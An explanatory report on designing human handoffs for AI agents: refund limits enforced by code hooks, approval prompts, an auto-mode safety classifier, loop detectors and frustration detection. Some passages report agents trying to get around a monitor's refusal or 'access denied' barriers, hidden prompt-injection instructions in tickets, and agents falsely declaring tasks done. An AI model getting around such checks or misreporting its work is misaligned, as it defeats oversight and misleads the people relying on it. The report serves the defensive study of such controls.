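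In a separate proposal in March 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC, 2026) asked whether callers should be able to transfer to a location in the United States. AnswerConnect objects that discouraging foreign call centers without any incentive to hire Americans could push companies toward AI.

Consumers in the European Union have no right that applies across all sectors to reach a person when a company uses a chatbot, according to a European Commission review cited in Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series*. A planned Digital Fairness Act could change this, though nothing yet guarantees that the proposal will include such a right. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission consults on Digital Fairness Act* (2025) notes that the Commission's consultation named customer-service chatbots among the problems with digital contracts. Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible, has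 said that he will propose the act before the end of 2026, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *EU proposal on Digital Fairness Act expected by the end of 2026* (2026).

### Customers who never ask

A customer who doesn't know that the agent is wrong has no reason to ask for a human, so convincing mistakes are less likely to prompt a request. Suppose the agent tells the owner of the damaged $89.99 item that the seller never refunds opened goods, although the policy contains no such rule. She believes it and leaves without asking for a human.

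Other customers don't ask for a person because they don't know one is available, or have learned from earlier bots that asking is pointless. A low number of requests is therefore weak evidence that an agent is doing well. If requests fall after a redesign, the agent may have improved, or the button for reaching a person may have become harder to find.

Many tasks have no user present. A coding agent that updates a software library overnight may work for hours before anyone reads the result, and the developer may see nothing wrong in the morning. During those hours, a person gets involved only if a written rule requires it, a check on the log triggers it or the agent itself decides to ask.

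## Which cases should a written policy send to a person?

A written policy can reserve certain cases for a person, whether or not the customer asks for one. Some rules name a topic, such as fraud, legal threats or medical risk. Others limit an action, such as a refund above a certain sum or a permanent deletion. A third kind covers requests that the policy doesn't clearly address.

| Kind of rule | What to check | What does the checking | When |
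|---|---|---|---|
| Named topic | The subject of the message | Keywords, a classifier or the agent | When the message arrives |
| Action limit | The tool call and its values | Ordinary code, or the agent | Just before the call runs |
| Policy gap | The request against the whole policy | A model, usually the agent | While the agent works out its answer |

### Named topics

A rule that sends every case on a topic to a person makes sense when mistakes on that topic are very expensive. If mishandling a stolen-card report costs $3,000, a $6 human review breaks even when the agent would mishandle 0.2% of reports. A company would need about 1,500 reports handled without an error to show with 95% confidence that the agent's failure rate is below that. Few companies have that many, so it is reasonable to send every stolen-card report to a person even if the agent seems to handle them well.

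A tutorial on the programming-education site freeCodeCamp shows how such a rule can work. Its author built a support agent in a 24-hour competition to answer tickets for Visa, the AI model Claude and the coding-test site HackerRank. A triage step reads each ticket and flags risky topics, including stolen cards, suspected fraud, requests to delete data and appeals against test scores. A short function in ordinary code then routes the ticket before any model drafts a reply. Flagged tickets go to a person. Harmless off-topic questions, such as one about the weather, get a standard refusal without involving a person.

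The author gives three reasons for keeping the language model out of this decision. A customer could hide instructions in a ticket that make the model treat fraud as routine. An update to the model could change its decisions overnight. And a model that both decides and answers tends to favour answering. The function has none of these problems, and fifteen short tests cover all its branches.

But the function routes tickets using only the flags. If triage doesn't flag "someone has been shopping with my Visa" as fraud, the function will misroute the ticket every time. The author found one ticket that mixed French and Spanish with a hidden instruction, but the patterns for detecting such attacks covered only English.

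The rule also sent easy work to people, because one risky request was enough to escalate a whole ticket, even when the other four requests in it were ordinary questions. The author recommends splitting such tickets and answering the easy parts. The agent came 9th of 1,349 entrants, but accuracy was the weakest of its four scores, which the author attributes to tuning the rules on only ten labelled tickets.

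### A refund limit in the prompt and in code

If the seller wants an employee to decide every refund over $500, it can add a sentence to the agent's prompt: "Transfer any refund over $500 to an employee." The model has to apply this rule at the right moment, work out the amount and call the transfer tool instead of the refund tool. It will usually do so, but it may issue a $620 refund because the customer writes that a manager approved it yesterday, or treat $480 for the item and $35 for shipping as two separate refunds under the limit.

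The seller can also put the limit in code that runs between the model and the payment system, in a stricter version of the study guide's $500 check:

```
before issue_refund(order, amount):
    total = refunds already paid on this order + amount
    if total > 500: block the call and open a case for an employee
    otherwise: let the call run
```

*Escalation and Human-in-the-Loop* recommends enforcing money limits with a hook, which is code that runs at a fixed point, such as just before a tool call. With a refund limit of 500, the model still decides when to call the refund tool and fills in the order number and amount. The hook then pauses the call, adds earlier refunds on the same order and compares the total with 500. If the total is higher, the hook blocks the call before it reaches the payment system and sends the model a message that an employee will decide. The paper recommends this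 method because a customer's claim about a manager has no effect on the comparison.

If the code compared only the amount of the current call with the limit, two refunds of $260 would pass. If the agent can also issue store credit through another tool, the limit doesn't apply there until someone adds it. The code also can't stop the agent from telling a customer that her $620 is on its way, which leaves the employee to honour the promise or take it back. The seller should therefore use the code to block the payment and the prompt to tell the agent not to promise it.

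Some rules can't be reduced to comparing numbers. A customer who mentions her lawyer might be threatening to sue or might just need an invoice for the lawyer, so a model has to interpret the message even if code decides what happens next.

OpenAI suggests rating each tool as low, medium or high risk to decide which actions need a limit. The rating depends on whether the tool can change anything, whether the change is reversible, which account permissions it needs and how much money is involved. OpenAI's two main reasons to involve a person are high-risk actions and repeated failure, and it expects developers to relax oversight of high-risk actions as an agent proves reliable. AWS also ties approval to risk, but includes a middle tier of actions that the agent takes alone and reports to someone. It warns against approval steps that leave the agent waiting forever when no reviewer is available.

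### How often do agents break written rules?

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares agents with and without a written policy that tells them when to stop and get the user's approval. The tests used realistic workplace applications, such as email and sales software, with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. Every task could be completed safely. The table gives the share of tests in which Astra and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced a bad outcome.

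| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any bad outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The written policy, only a few instructions long, prevented about four in five of Sol's unauthorized transactions. It made less difference to Astra, which did much better than Sol without it. Both models still made some unauthorized transactions with the policy, so a seller that relied on the prompt alone would have to tolerate some unauthorized payments.

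OpenAI designed the tests to provoke mistakes, so these percentages don't measure how often agents break rules in ordinary use. OpenAI was also testing its own models. The tests count bad outcomes, so an agent that skipped a required confirmation without causing harm might not appear in the figures.

Code can block a tool call, but the agent may then look for another way to get the same result. In another test, a second model had just refused to let the agent run a command. Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying something similar, and in 0.3% it exploited a gap in the checking software. Astra never tried. When the barrier was a warning from the environment, such as an "access denied" error, Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of these situations had low stakes, but a developer who blocks the refund tool should still check what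 else the agent could use to move money.

### Asking before a consequential action

A computer-use agent operates a browser by looking at the screen and clicking. A hook is harder to write for such an agent because software can have trouble distinguishing a click that buys shoes from one that opens a menu. Developers therefore train the model to ask for approval before consequential actions.

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes an early policy that sorted actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse them. Before adding safeguards, OpenAI gave Operator, its first browser agent, 100 tasks like those it expected from users. The agent made 13 mistakes, eight of which were easy to undo within minutes. The others included an email to the wrong recipient and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI then trained the model to ask the user before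 taking risky actions and to refuse some tasks, such as trading stocks. On sensitive sites such as email, the agent also paused whenever the user stopped watching.

These confirmations are usually measured by recall, the share of actions needing confirmation on which the agent asks for it. Operator averaged 92% on 607 tasks in 20 categories. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports 91% for Operator's successor, which OpenAI considers an underestimate because of flaws in the test. Recall was higher for critical actions, at 100% for financial transactions and 99.9% for high-stakes messages. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports similar scores of 100% for financial transactions, 98% for high-stakes communication and 94% for confirmations in general.

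Recall doesn't count needless questions, and neither does the "escalation accuracy" in Anthropic's developer guide. OpenAI tracks such questions separately in its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, as "requesting unnecessary confirmations".

How often an agent asks for confirmation doesn't show whether users notice its mistakes. OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from Operator's mistakes by about 90%. If the agent asks before 92% of risky actions and mistakes are spread evenly across those actions, users would have to catch about 98% of the mistakes shown to them to reach that reduction. If they caught only half, the reduction would be 46%.

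### When people approve everything

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval before every file write and shell command (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). Users accepted 93% of these prompts (Anthropic, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*), and by August 2026 they accepted 97% (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Most commands are safe and a careful reader would approve them too, so these rates don't prove that users had stopped reading. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, but a user can dislike a plan without thinking it dangerous.

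An experiment by Anthropic gives better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

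The testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose, so developers with a live database may be more careful. But the low stakes don't explain why the testers became less careful as they saw more prompts, since the stakes stayed the same. The result also fits how people used the real product, where a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips all permission prompts.

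Anthropic's response was auto mode, which replaces most of the prompts with an automatic check. Actions that only read data, and edits to files inside the project, run without this check. A second model checks everything else against more than twenty rules, which forbid actions such as mass deletion, disabling logs or sending internal data outside. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. A blocked action goes back to the agent with an instruction to find a safer way. A person steps in if the agent asks for permission or is blocked too many times.

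This design lies between a rule in the prompt and a rule in code. A model separate from the one doing the task interprets the rules, and the software enforces its decision.

The classifier works in two stages. A quick filter errs on the side of blocking, and a slower stage then reasons about whatever the filter flagged. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees, the filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, and both stages together blocked 0.4%. But adding the second stage also raised the share of misses from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate with both stages could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

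If 20 of 10,000 actions were dangerous, then at these rates the classifier would stop about 17 of them, along with about 40 harmless ones. A person who read all 10,000 prompts as carelessly as the average tester would stop about three of the dangerous ones. Anthropic found a similar gap when it ran the classifier on the commands from its experiment. The classifier blocked 89% of them, and there were only six cases in which a tester caught a command that the classifier had allowed. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in that comparison.

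Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so part of this difference may be due to differences in the users and their tasks.

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers, but the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Auto mode's classifier is designed to always block some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, even if the user asks for them. To take these actions, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand, which is harder to do by reflex than clicking "approve".

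A lower refund limit could create the same problem for the seller. With a limit of $50 instead of $500, employees might start approving even the $900 refunds without reading them.

### Requests the policy doesn't cover

*Escalation and Human-in-the-Loop* lists policy gaps among its "clear rules", in the same table as the money limit. But its example of a policy gap is a customer who wants the seller to match a competitor's price, and an agent can't settle that request by comparing numbers.

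To reach the guide's answer, the agent has to find the clause on price adjustments, see that it doesn't cover competitors, and decide whether the seller left them out on purpose or never thought about them. An experienced employee might know which, but the agent can rely only on the policy's text.

When the policy doesn't cover a request, the agent may make up a plausible rule and tell the customer, for example, that the seller matches competitors' prices within 14 days. It may also hand over too many requests, because almost every request has some detail that the policy doesn't mention. Few customers with a broken gift need a manager, even though a policy on damaged goods probably has no clause on gifts.

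To catch gaps in a policy, some developers have the agent search it and hand off when no passage is similar enough to the request. The freeCodeCamp agent did this with a similarity cut-off of 0.30, which its author chose from a plot of ten tickets. This method can catch topics the policy omits entirely, but it would probably miss the competitor's price, because that request closely resembles the clause on price adjustments. A poor search can also miss a relevant clause, so the agent hands off a request that the policy covers.

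The best available evidence on how well a model makes this kind of judgment comes from auto mode, where a classifier decides whether a user's instructions cover a specific action that she may never have mentioned. By default, Anthropic has the classifier treat anything the user hasn't authorized as forbidden. A request to "clean up my branches", for example, doesn't permit the agent to delete a whole batch of them.

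Even with this default, the classifier missed 17% of the real cases. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as having the user's consent. It might take "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's prompt, but every fix it found did more harm than good. Shop policies are a different subject, but the competitor's price raises the same difficulty of applying general words to a case that nobody mentioned.

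A policy gap is an observable trigger only in a limited sense, because the handoff happens only if the model detects the gap in time.

The seller can make this easier by writing down what the agent should do when no clause applies. The rule "Refuse any price adjustment not listed here" saves employees' time but turns away some customers whom a manager would have wanted to keep. Changing "Refuse" to "Transfer" keeps those customers but costs $6 per transfer. Once employees have handled a few requests about competitors' prices, the seller can add a clause that lets the agent answer such requests itself.

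### When rules go out of date

A refund limit that made sense when it was set can become wasteful as the seller's products change. Suppose the seller starts stocking $600 washing machines. Every full refund on one now goes to an employee, even when the customer is plainly owed the money. If the agent gets 0.5% of these refunds wrong and each mistake costs the full $600, the seller spends $6 reviewing each case to save an average of $3.

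A list of topics that require a person misses any case nobody foresaw. For example, a list that includes stolen cards won't cover stolen loyalty points unless someone thought to add them. Auto mode instead exempts a short list of safe actions and checks everything else, so it checks unanticipated actions from the first day but also checks more harmless ones.

Rules are easier to update when they are separate from the model. OpenAI puts its confirmation policy in the instructions the model receives with each task, so the company can change the policy without retraining. Developers who build on the model can adapt the policy to their own products.

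Even an up-to-date policy can't catch every case that needs a person. An agent can be handling a permitted request for a refund under the limit, with a clear policy to follow, and still spend an hour looking up the same order without finding it.

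## How can a system tell that an agent is stuck?

An agent that keeps searching for a missing order may never report that it is stuck, but the repeated searches are in its log. Developers can check for six signs of a stall.

| Sign | Example |
|---|---|
| The same action with the same result | Two searches for order 48817, both empty |
| The same error after several retries | Three timeouts in a row from the payment system |
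| Alternation between two states | A coding agent switches a library to version 2, back to version 1, then to version 2 again |
| No change in the state of the task | Ten edits to a program, and the same four tests still fail |
| A spent budget | The agent has used all 50 of its steps, or all of its time or money |
| A rephrased complaint | "My parcel hasn't come", and two messages later "I still have nothing" |

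Repetition is the easiest sign to check. The software converts each tool call and its arguments into a short code, called a hash, and looks for the same code among recent steps. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines a loop as two matching actions, at steps i and j, that lie within a window of W steps:

hash(action i) = hash(action j), with 0 < j − i ≤ W

A window of one step catches only immediate repeats. A window of two also catches an agent that alternates between two actions.

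Checking the state of the task takes more preparation, because a developer has to decide what counts as state. For a refund, the state might be whether the agent has confirmed the customer's identity, found the order and checked the claim. A spent budget is easy to check for, but it shows only that the task has used a lot of resources. Recognizing that a customer has rephrased a complaint usually takes a language model, because she may not reuse any of her earlier words.

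### Three detectors

OpenHands is an open-source coding agent whose stuck detector is on by default. According to OpenHands' *Agent Stuck Detector*, the software flags the agent when:

- the same action gives the same result four times
- the same action gives an error three times
- the agent sends three messages in a row without user input or meaningful progress
- two pairs of actions and results alternate for six cycles
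- the agent keeps exceeding its context window, which is the amount of text the model can read at once

The software can then halt the run. It ignores timestamps and ID numbers when it compares actions, but it also compares the agent's stated reasoning, so an agent that explains the same call differently each time may escape detection. It checks only what happened after the user's last message. That suits a coding agent working alone, but in a support chat every new complaint would restart the count.

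Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, counts repeated tool calls and repeated sentences, and has a language model check the conversation at intervals (Google, 2025). By default, a fast model, Gemini 3 Flash, does this check, and the stronger Gemini 3 Pro double-checks it. The default settings don't limit the number of turns. In June 2026, Google replaced Gemini CLI with Antigravity CLI for unpaid and Google One users (Gemini CLI, 2026).

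The limit for tool calls is five identical calls in a row, according to *loop_guard.rs* in koda_core, a software library that copies the approach. The first detection adds a message telling the model to reconsider, and a second stops the run. A comment in the same file claims that two rival coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, have no loop detection and rely on the model instead.

Magentic-One, which Microsoft released in 2024, relies more heavily on a model's judgment. One model, the orchestrator, plans the work and assigns it to other agents, such as one that browses the web and one that writes code. Before each assignment it fills in a *progress ledger* by answering five questions:

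1. Is the request complete?
2. Is the team repeating itself?
3. Is it making progress?
4. Which agent should act next?
5. What should that agent do?

Ordinary code then updates a stall counter, adding one if the orchestrator reports repetition or a lack of progress and otherwise subtracting one, though never going below zero. When the counter reaches a limit (three by default in Microsoft's AutoGen library), the orchestrator revises its list of known facts, writes a new plan and starts again.

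The ledger can detect stalls that a search for identical calls would miss, such as three differently worded web searches that all find nothing useful. But it is partly a self-report, because the model that judges the progress also wrote the plan. Anyone can verify that the counter reached three, but not that the model judged progress correctly each time. If the orchestrator alternates between reporting progress and no progress, it will never trigger a new plan, because the counter never rises above one.

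### One failed lookup under seven rules

Other systems use different limits. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, records a loop at the second identical call by default, blocks the call at the third and stops the run at the sixth. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, adds a note to the result of the third identical call in a row and ends the turn at the 20th (*Tool-loop detection*). *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses the strictest definition, counting as a loop any repeated call that returns exactly the same result as before.

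Suppose the customer with the damaged item mistypes her order number, and the agent keeps searching for it:

```
1  find_customer("dana@example.com")  ->  found
2  find_order("48817")                ->  error: no such order
3  find_order("48817")                ->  error: no such order
4  find_order("48817")                ->  error: no such order
   (every later step is the same)
```

| Rule | Fires at step | What happens |
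|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' definition | 3 | The step counts as a loop |
| OpenRouter | 3, 4 and 7 | Record, then block, then stop |
| OpenHands | 4 | The run can halt |
| OpenClaw | 4 and 21 | A note to the model, then the turn ends |
| Magentic-One | 5 | A new plan |
| Gemini CLI | 6 | A message to the model |
| Cap of 50 steps | 50 | The run stops |

The OpenHands figure assumes that the agent also repeats its reasoning word for word. If the tool returned "no such order" as an ordinary result rather than an error, OpenHands would wait until step 5. The Magentic-One figure assumes that the orchestrator reviews every step and reports no progress from step 3 on.

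If the agent instead tried "48817", "#48817", "order 48817" and so on, the rules that match identical calls would never trigger. The orchestrator might still detect the lack of progress, but if it didn't, the agent would continue until it reached the cap.

### How accurate are the detectors?

A trained detector can recognize actions that differ in form but have the same effect. In *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents*, Wei, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to classify short stretches of an agent's recent actions and reasoning as stalled or not. It classified 93.9% of held-out stretches correctly. It caught 92% of the stalled stretches, and 91% of those it flagged were stalled.

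"Really" here means according to a stronger model, since no people labelled the data. Wei and colleagues also discarded stretches that got different labels when labelled more than once, which probably removed some of the hardest cases.

Even a detector this accurate can raise many false alarms if it runs after every step. The reported figures imply that it flagged about 5% of the healthy stretches. If its errors were independent, a healthy run of 20 steps would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The true chance is probably lower, because neighbouring stretches overlap and so their errors tend to coincide. Wei and colleagues respond to an alarm by switching to a stronger model, which costs at most a few cents per step. A seller that responded with a $6 handoff would do better to wait for several alarms in a row.

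An agent that has stalled may still complete its task. Chen and colleagues tested agents on CodeGym, a benchmark that turns coding problems into tasks with many tool calls. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, failed in 85% of the runs that contained a loop and 68% of those that didn't. The much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro failed in 48% and 12%, respectively. Averaged over six models, about 40% of the runs with loops still succeeded.

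For Qwen3-8B, a single loop is a weak predictor of failure. The model looped in 57% of runs in the main test. If the rate was similar in the runs used to compare failures, a rule that handed every looping run to a human would hand over about 63% of the failures and 39% of the successes. That gives an AUROC of about 0.62, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Waiting for a third or fourth repeat might predict failure better, but Chen and colleagues don't report this.

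Experiments by Chen and colleagues also show why the check should use the software's full log. To save space, agents on long tasks often replace their older history with a summary. Qwen3-8B looped in 29% of runs with its full history and 57% with summaries. In a separate test, it repeated its most recent call 3% of the time when the record of that call was present and 49% when the researchers had deleted it. An agent that has lost the record of an action may fail to detect that it is repeating it, and so may an orchestrator that reads only the summary.

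### Where to set the limit

An agent with a low retry limit hands over cases that another attempt would have solved, while one with a high limit wastes retries on cases that no retry can solve. Suppose 100 order lookups fail on the first try, 60 because the database is briefly overloaded and 40 because the order number is wrong. Each retry of one of the first 60 has a 50% chance of working. The agent hands over any case it hasn't solved by the last retry.

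| Retries allowed | Needless handoffs | Retries wasted on wrong numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 40 |
| 2 | 15 | 80 |
| 3 | about 8 | 120 |
| 5 | about 2 | 200 |
| 10 | about 0 | 400 |

Allowing five retries instead of three saves about $34 in handoffs and adds about 91 retries, so it is worthwhile if a retry costs less than 37 cents. Allowing ten instead of five is worthwhile only if a retry costs less than about 5 cents. A database lookup costs far less than that, unless a customer is waiting for the answer. Rerunning a 20-minute software test can cost more.

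If its tools distinguish the two errors, the seller can set a separate retry limit for each, which works better than any single limit. The agent should retry several times, with a pause between attempts, after "Database busy", but not at all after "No such order", because the same order number will fail again.

An agent that runs without a limit can be expensive. In a forum post titled *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a developer complains that a model repeated tool calls for hours, in some cases 37, and that 83 requests in one day cost more than £400. Nobody has verified the account, but a spending cap would have limited such a loss whatever its cause.

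A cap also has to cover the right loop. If an agent may take 20 turns to draft a reply, but a second model can reject the draft and restart the agent any number of times, the total number of turns has no limit. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents IAL-Scan, a tool that searches an agent's code for such gaps before the agent runs. It traces the paths by which the program can return to an earlier step and checks whether a stopping condition covers the whole cycle.

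### When repetition is normal

Agents sometimes need to repeat an action to complete a task. A coding agent that starts a ten-minute build, for example, may check its status every 30 seconds and get "still running" each time. This practice, called *polling*, looks like a loop, so OpenHands could flag it at the fourth check, after two minutes, even though the agent is right to wait.

Identical calls can also have different effects. An agent reading a long list may call `next_page()` 40 times and get a new page each time. OpenClaw compares only the calls, so it would end the turn at the 20th call, while OpenHands also compares the results and would let the agent continue. But comparing results can miss a real loop if each error message contains a new request number, because no two messages match.

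A rule that counts how often an agent uses each tool would wrongly stop some batch edits, such as correcting the same spelling in 60 files, because the agent calls one editing tool 60 times. A rule that compares arguments would let the agent continue, because the arguments differ in each call.

Developers can make exceptions for particular tools. OpenRouter's *Doom Loop Detection* describes a setting that records repeated calls to a harmless tool instead of blocking them. Developers can also count only repeats that occur within a short period. *Tool Loop Detection*, a guide to an AI agent's settings, sets the limit at three identical calls within 30 seconds. This rule doesn't flag an agent that polls once a minute, but it also misses a real loop in which every call takes 20 seconds. Often the cleanest fix is a tool that waits for a build to finish and returns once, so the agent doesn't need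 to poll.

### What to do with a stalled agent

The right response depends on why the agent stalled. If an order number is wrong, for example, the agent should ask the customer to check it. A stronger model would search for the same wrong number, and an employee would probably start by asking the customer to check it too.

If the agent has chosen a bad approach, the simplest response is to tell it so, but small models may not benefit. Chen and colleagues tried blocking repeated calls and returning the earlier result instead. Qwen3-8B still tried to repeat a call in 71% of tasks, about as many as without the block, and its success rate stayed at 25%. Prompting it to reflect when it got stuck didn't help either. Stronger models may respond better to such messages.

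Better evidence supports switching to another model. Wei and colleagues tested this on OSWorld, a set of tasks on a desktop computer. A small model, EvoCUA-8B, solved 43.3% of the tasks alone, at 2.2 cents per task. Handing control to the larger Kimi K2.5 at signs of trouble raised this to 58.2%, at 5.1 cents. Using Kimi K2.5 throughout solved 60.1% but cost 13.2 cents. Only part of the improvement from switching came from detecting stalls, because a second detector, which looks for agents that have strayed from the goal, also contributed.

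Some stalls need a person from the start. An agent that keeps getting "access denied" lacks permission, and switching to a stronger model won't grant it. A stronger model may also be better at finding a way around the barrier, which the agents in OpenAI's tests sometimes tried to do. A customer who keeps rephrasing her complaint because she understands the agent's answer and rejects it also needs a person, one who can make a different decision.

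When the agent stops, its summary for the employee should also explain why it couldn't finish and what would help, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends. Here the employee might read: "The customer's identity is confirmed. There is no order 48817 under this account or any other. I need the order number from the confirmation email."

### Failures that never look like a stall

Stall detection is inherently delayed, because a pattern takes several steps to appear. If the agent ships a replacement to the wrong address at step 3 and begins to loop at step 20, the parcel may be gone before any rule fires.

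Some agents fail without stalling. Wei and colleagues found that a sizable share of failed runs ended with the agent declaring the task done. The agent might have opened the wrong page early on and then taken sensible steps there. To catch this, their second detector looks for moments when the agent seems to have completed part of the task, and a stronger model then compares the screen with the user's goal. These moments are harder to recognize than a stall. The detector found 65% of them, and 59% of the moments it flagged were correct. An agent may also recognize that it is stuck and stop repeating itself by submitting an answer, even though the problem remains.

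Chen and colleagues' main result shows that an agent can stop looping and still fail almost as often. They trained Qwen3-8B to avoid loops, using its own repeated calls as bad examples and the later steps that broke the loop as good ones. The share of runs with a loop fell from 57.3% to 6.1%, but the success rate barely changed, from 25.1% to 25.9%. More than nine in ten of the remaining failures must therefore have come from runs without a loop. At points where the original model had looped, the trained model submitted a final answer in 24% of cases, up from 4%. Training larger models the same way raised their success rates by about seven points, so avoiding loops can help. But a loop detector tuned on the original Qwen3-8B would miss most of the trained model's failures.

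A customer service agent can give a wrong answer in a single turn. The agent that invented a rule against refunding opened goods did not repeat itself, received no errors and used almost none of its budget, so the log may show no sign of trouble until the customer replies angrily.

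## Is an angry customer a reason to hand off?

An angry reply may be the first sign that an agent has given a wrong answer, but it may also come from a customer whose lamp arrived broken and whom the agent can help in a minute. A trigger based on anger hands off both customers, so it helps to know how often each case occurs and how well software detects anger.

### How software scores a customer's mood

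The simplest tools look up words in a list. SentiStrength, for example, gives each message a positive score from 1 to 5 and a negative score from −1 to −5, then adds the two, so a message that scores 2 and −4 is negative overall. A trained classifier learns from messages that people have labelled. A large language model needs no such training, because a developer can describe frustration in a prompt and have the model read the whole conversation. On the phone, software can also measure the volume, speed and pitch of a caller's speech.

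A company makes a trigger by picking a score above which the agent hands off. Cognizant's *How to time the chatbot-to-human handoff* (2026), a consulting firm's advice to telecoms and media companies, suggests raising the customer's score when they say things like "This is ridiculous", "always" or "every time", or when they stop saying "please" and start giving orders.

*Stupid robot, I want to speak to a human!* (Hernandez Caralt, Sekulić and colleagues, 2024) compared several methods for detecting frustration on 555 real conversations with a system that books appointments and routes calls. Three people had judged whether each customer was frustrated, and they found that about a third were.

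| Method | Frustrated conversations it flagged | Flagged conversations that were frustrated |
|---|---|---|
| List of insults and angry words | 1% | 100% |
| Sentiment classifier, last message only | 58% | 51% |
| Sentiment classifier, whole conversation | 92% | 34% |
| GPT-4o, whole conversation | 96% | 74% |

The word list missed almost all the frustrated customers because few of them swore. They averaged about three words a turn and often showed frustration by repeating themselves. The sentiment classifier did badly on whole conversations, partly because it counted the system's own apologies as negative. GPT-4o did much better, but it sometimes wrongly labeled customers as frustrated when they kept declining appointment times.

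Even a good detector can send a lot of work to people. GPT-4o flagged about 43% of these conversations. At $6 per handoff, a seller with the same rate would spend about $2,600 per 1,000 conversations. The rate is probably lower elsewhere, since Hernandez Caralt and colleagues chose two stages of the conversation that often cause frustration. Some of the frustration came from a lack of suitable appointments, which an employee looking at the same full calendar could do little about.

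The three judges also agreed only moderately with each other, so some of the software's apparent errors may be cases where it was unclear whether the person was frustrated.

### Sarcasm, dialect and language

Word lists are especially bad at detecting sarcasm. "Great, a third broken lamp, thank you so much" has two friendly phrases and one negative word. A model that reads the whole conversation has a better chance of catching the sarcasm, because the earlier messages mention the first two broken lamps.

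Emotion detectors can also wrongly detect anger more often in some groups of customers than in others. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 875 tweets from Los Angeles, about half of them with many features of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Only African American speakers of AAVE judged the emotions in that half. SpanEmo, a popular classifier, wrongly detected anger in 60% of the AAVE-heavy tweets that had none, compared with 25% of the other tweets without anger. GPT-4o-mini made fewer such mistakes overall, but its rate was 2.8 times as high on the AAVE-heavy tweets as on the rest.

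The exact rates may not carry over to customer service. The tweets date from 2010 to 2014, and only one or two people judged each AAVE-heavy tweet. Dorn and colleagues also counted an emotion as present at a score of just 0.05, which probably raised SpanEmo's false alarms for both groups. But all four of the better detectors falsely detected anger more than twice as often on AAVE, so a stricter cut-off may not remove the gap.

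A seller that relied on such a detector would transfer many AAVE speakers who were calm. Some might be glad to reach a person sooner, but the employee would start the conversation expecting an angry customer. Politeness also differs between languages, and someone writing in her second language may leave out "please" without being annoyed.

### Two customers

Suppose a customer writes in capitals that her lamp arrived smashed and she wants a new one now. The policy entitles her to a replacement, the order is easy to find, and the lamp is in stock. An employee would send her a new lamp, which the agent can also do.

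Another customer writes, "Sorry to bother you! Could you tell me what the $14 charge marked ADJ-7 on my bill is for?" The billing system doesn't explain the code, and only someone in the accounts department can find out. If the seller hands off only when a customer is angry, it pays $6 to hand off the first customer and leaves the second with an agent that may invent an answer.

These cases support the exam guide's objection that a customer's mood does not indicate how complex the task is, but they show only that the two sometimes don't match. Handing off angry customers saves money if the agent would fail more than 10% of them, the break-even rate from the refund example.

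The earlier agent fails in 80 of 1,000 cases. Suppose 100 of those 1,000 customers are angry. If anger is unrelated to failure, the agent fails eight of them, and handing over all 100 costs $600 and saves $480. If it fails 12 of them, the same handoffs save $720. The correlation between anger and failure in the second case is only 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so anger could still justify a handoff even if the objection is nearly correct.

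### Does anger predict failure?

No published study seems to have measured how often an agent fails angry customers compared with calm ones. The nearest evidence comes from support tickets handled by people and from simulated customers.

Werner, Tapuc and colleagues (2020), in *How angry are your customers?*, ran three sentiment tools on 10,172 emails from 655 IBM support tickets. Some customers had escalated their tickets, meaning they asked for extra help because they found the support inadequate. One tool gave customers' emails an average sentiment, on a scale from −1 to 1, of 0.12 in escalated tickets and 0.19 in the others. But the average anger score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was almost the same, at 0.075 in escalated tickets and 0.070 in the others.

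The other two tools even found slightly less negative language in the escalated tickets. The clearer difference was a lack of positive language, so Cognizant's advice to watch for disappearing politeness fits these results better than a search for angry words does. Werner and colleagues didn't test whether any of these scores could predict an escalation. They also seem to have included emails written after the escalation, when the customer already had a reason to sound colder.

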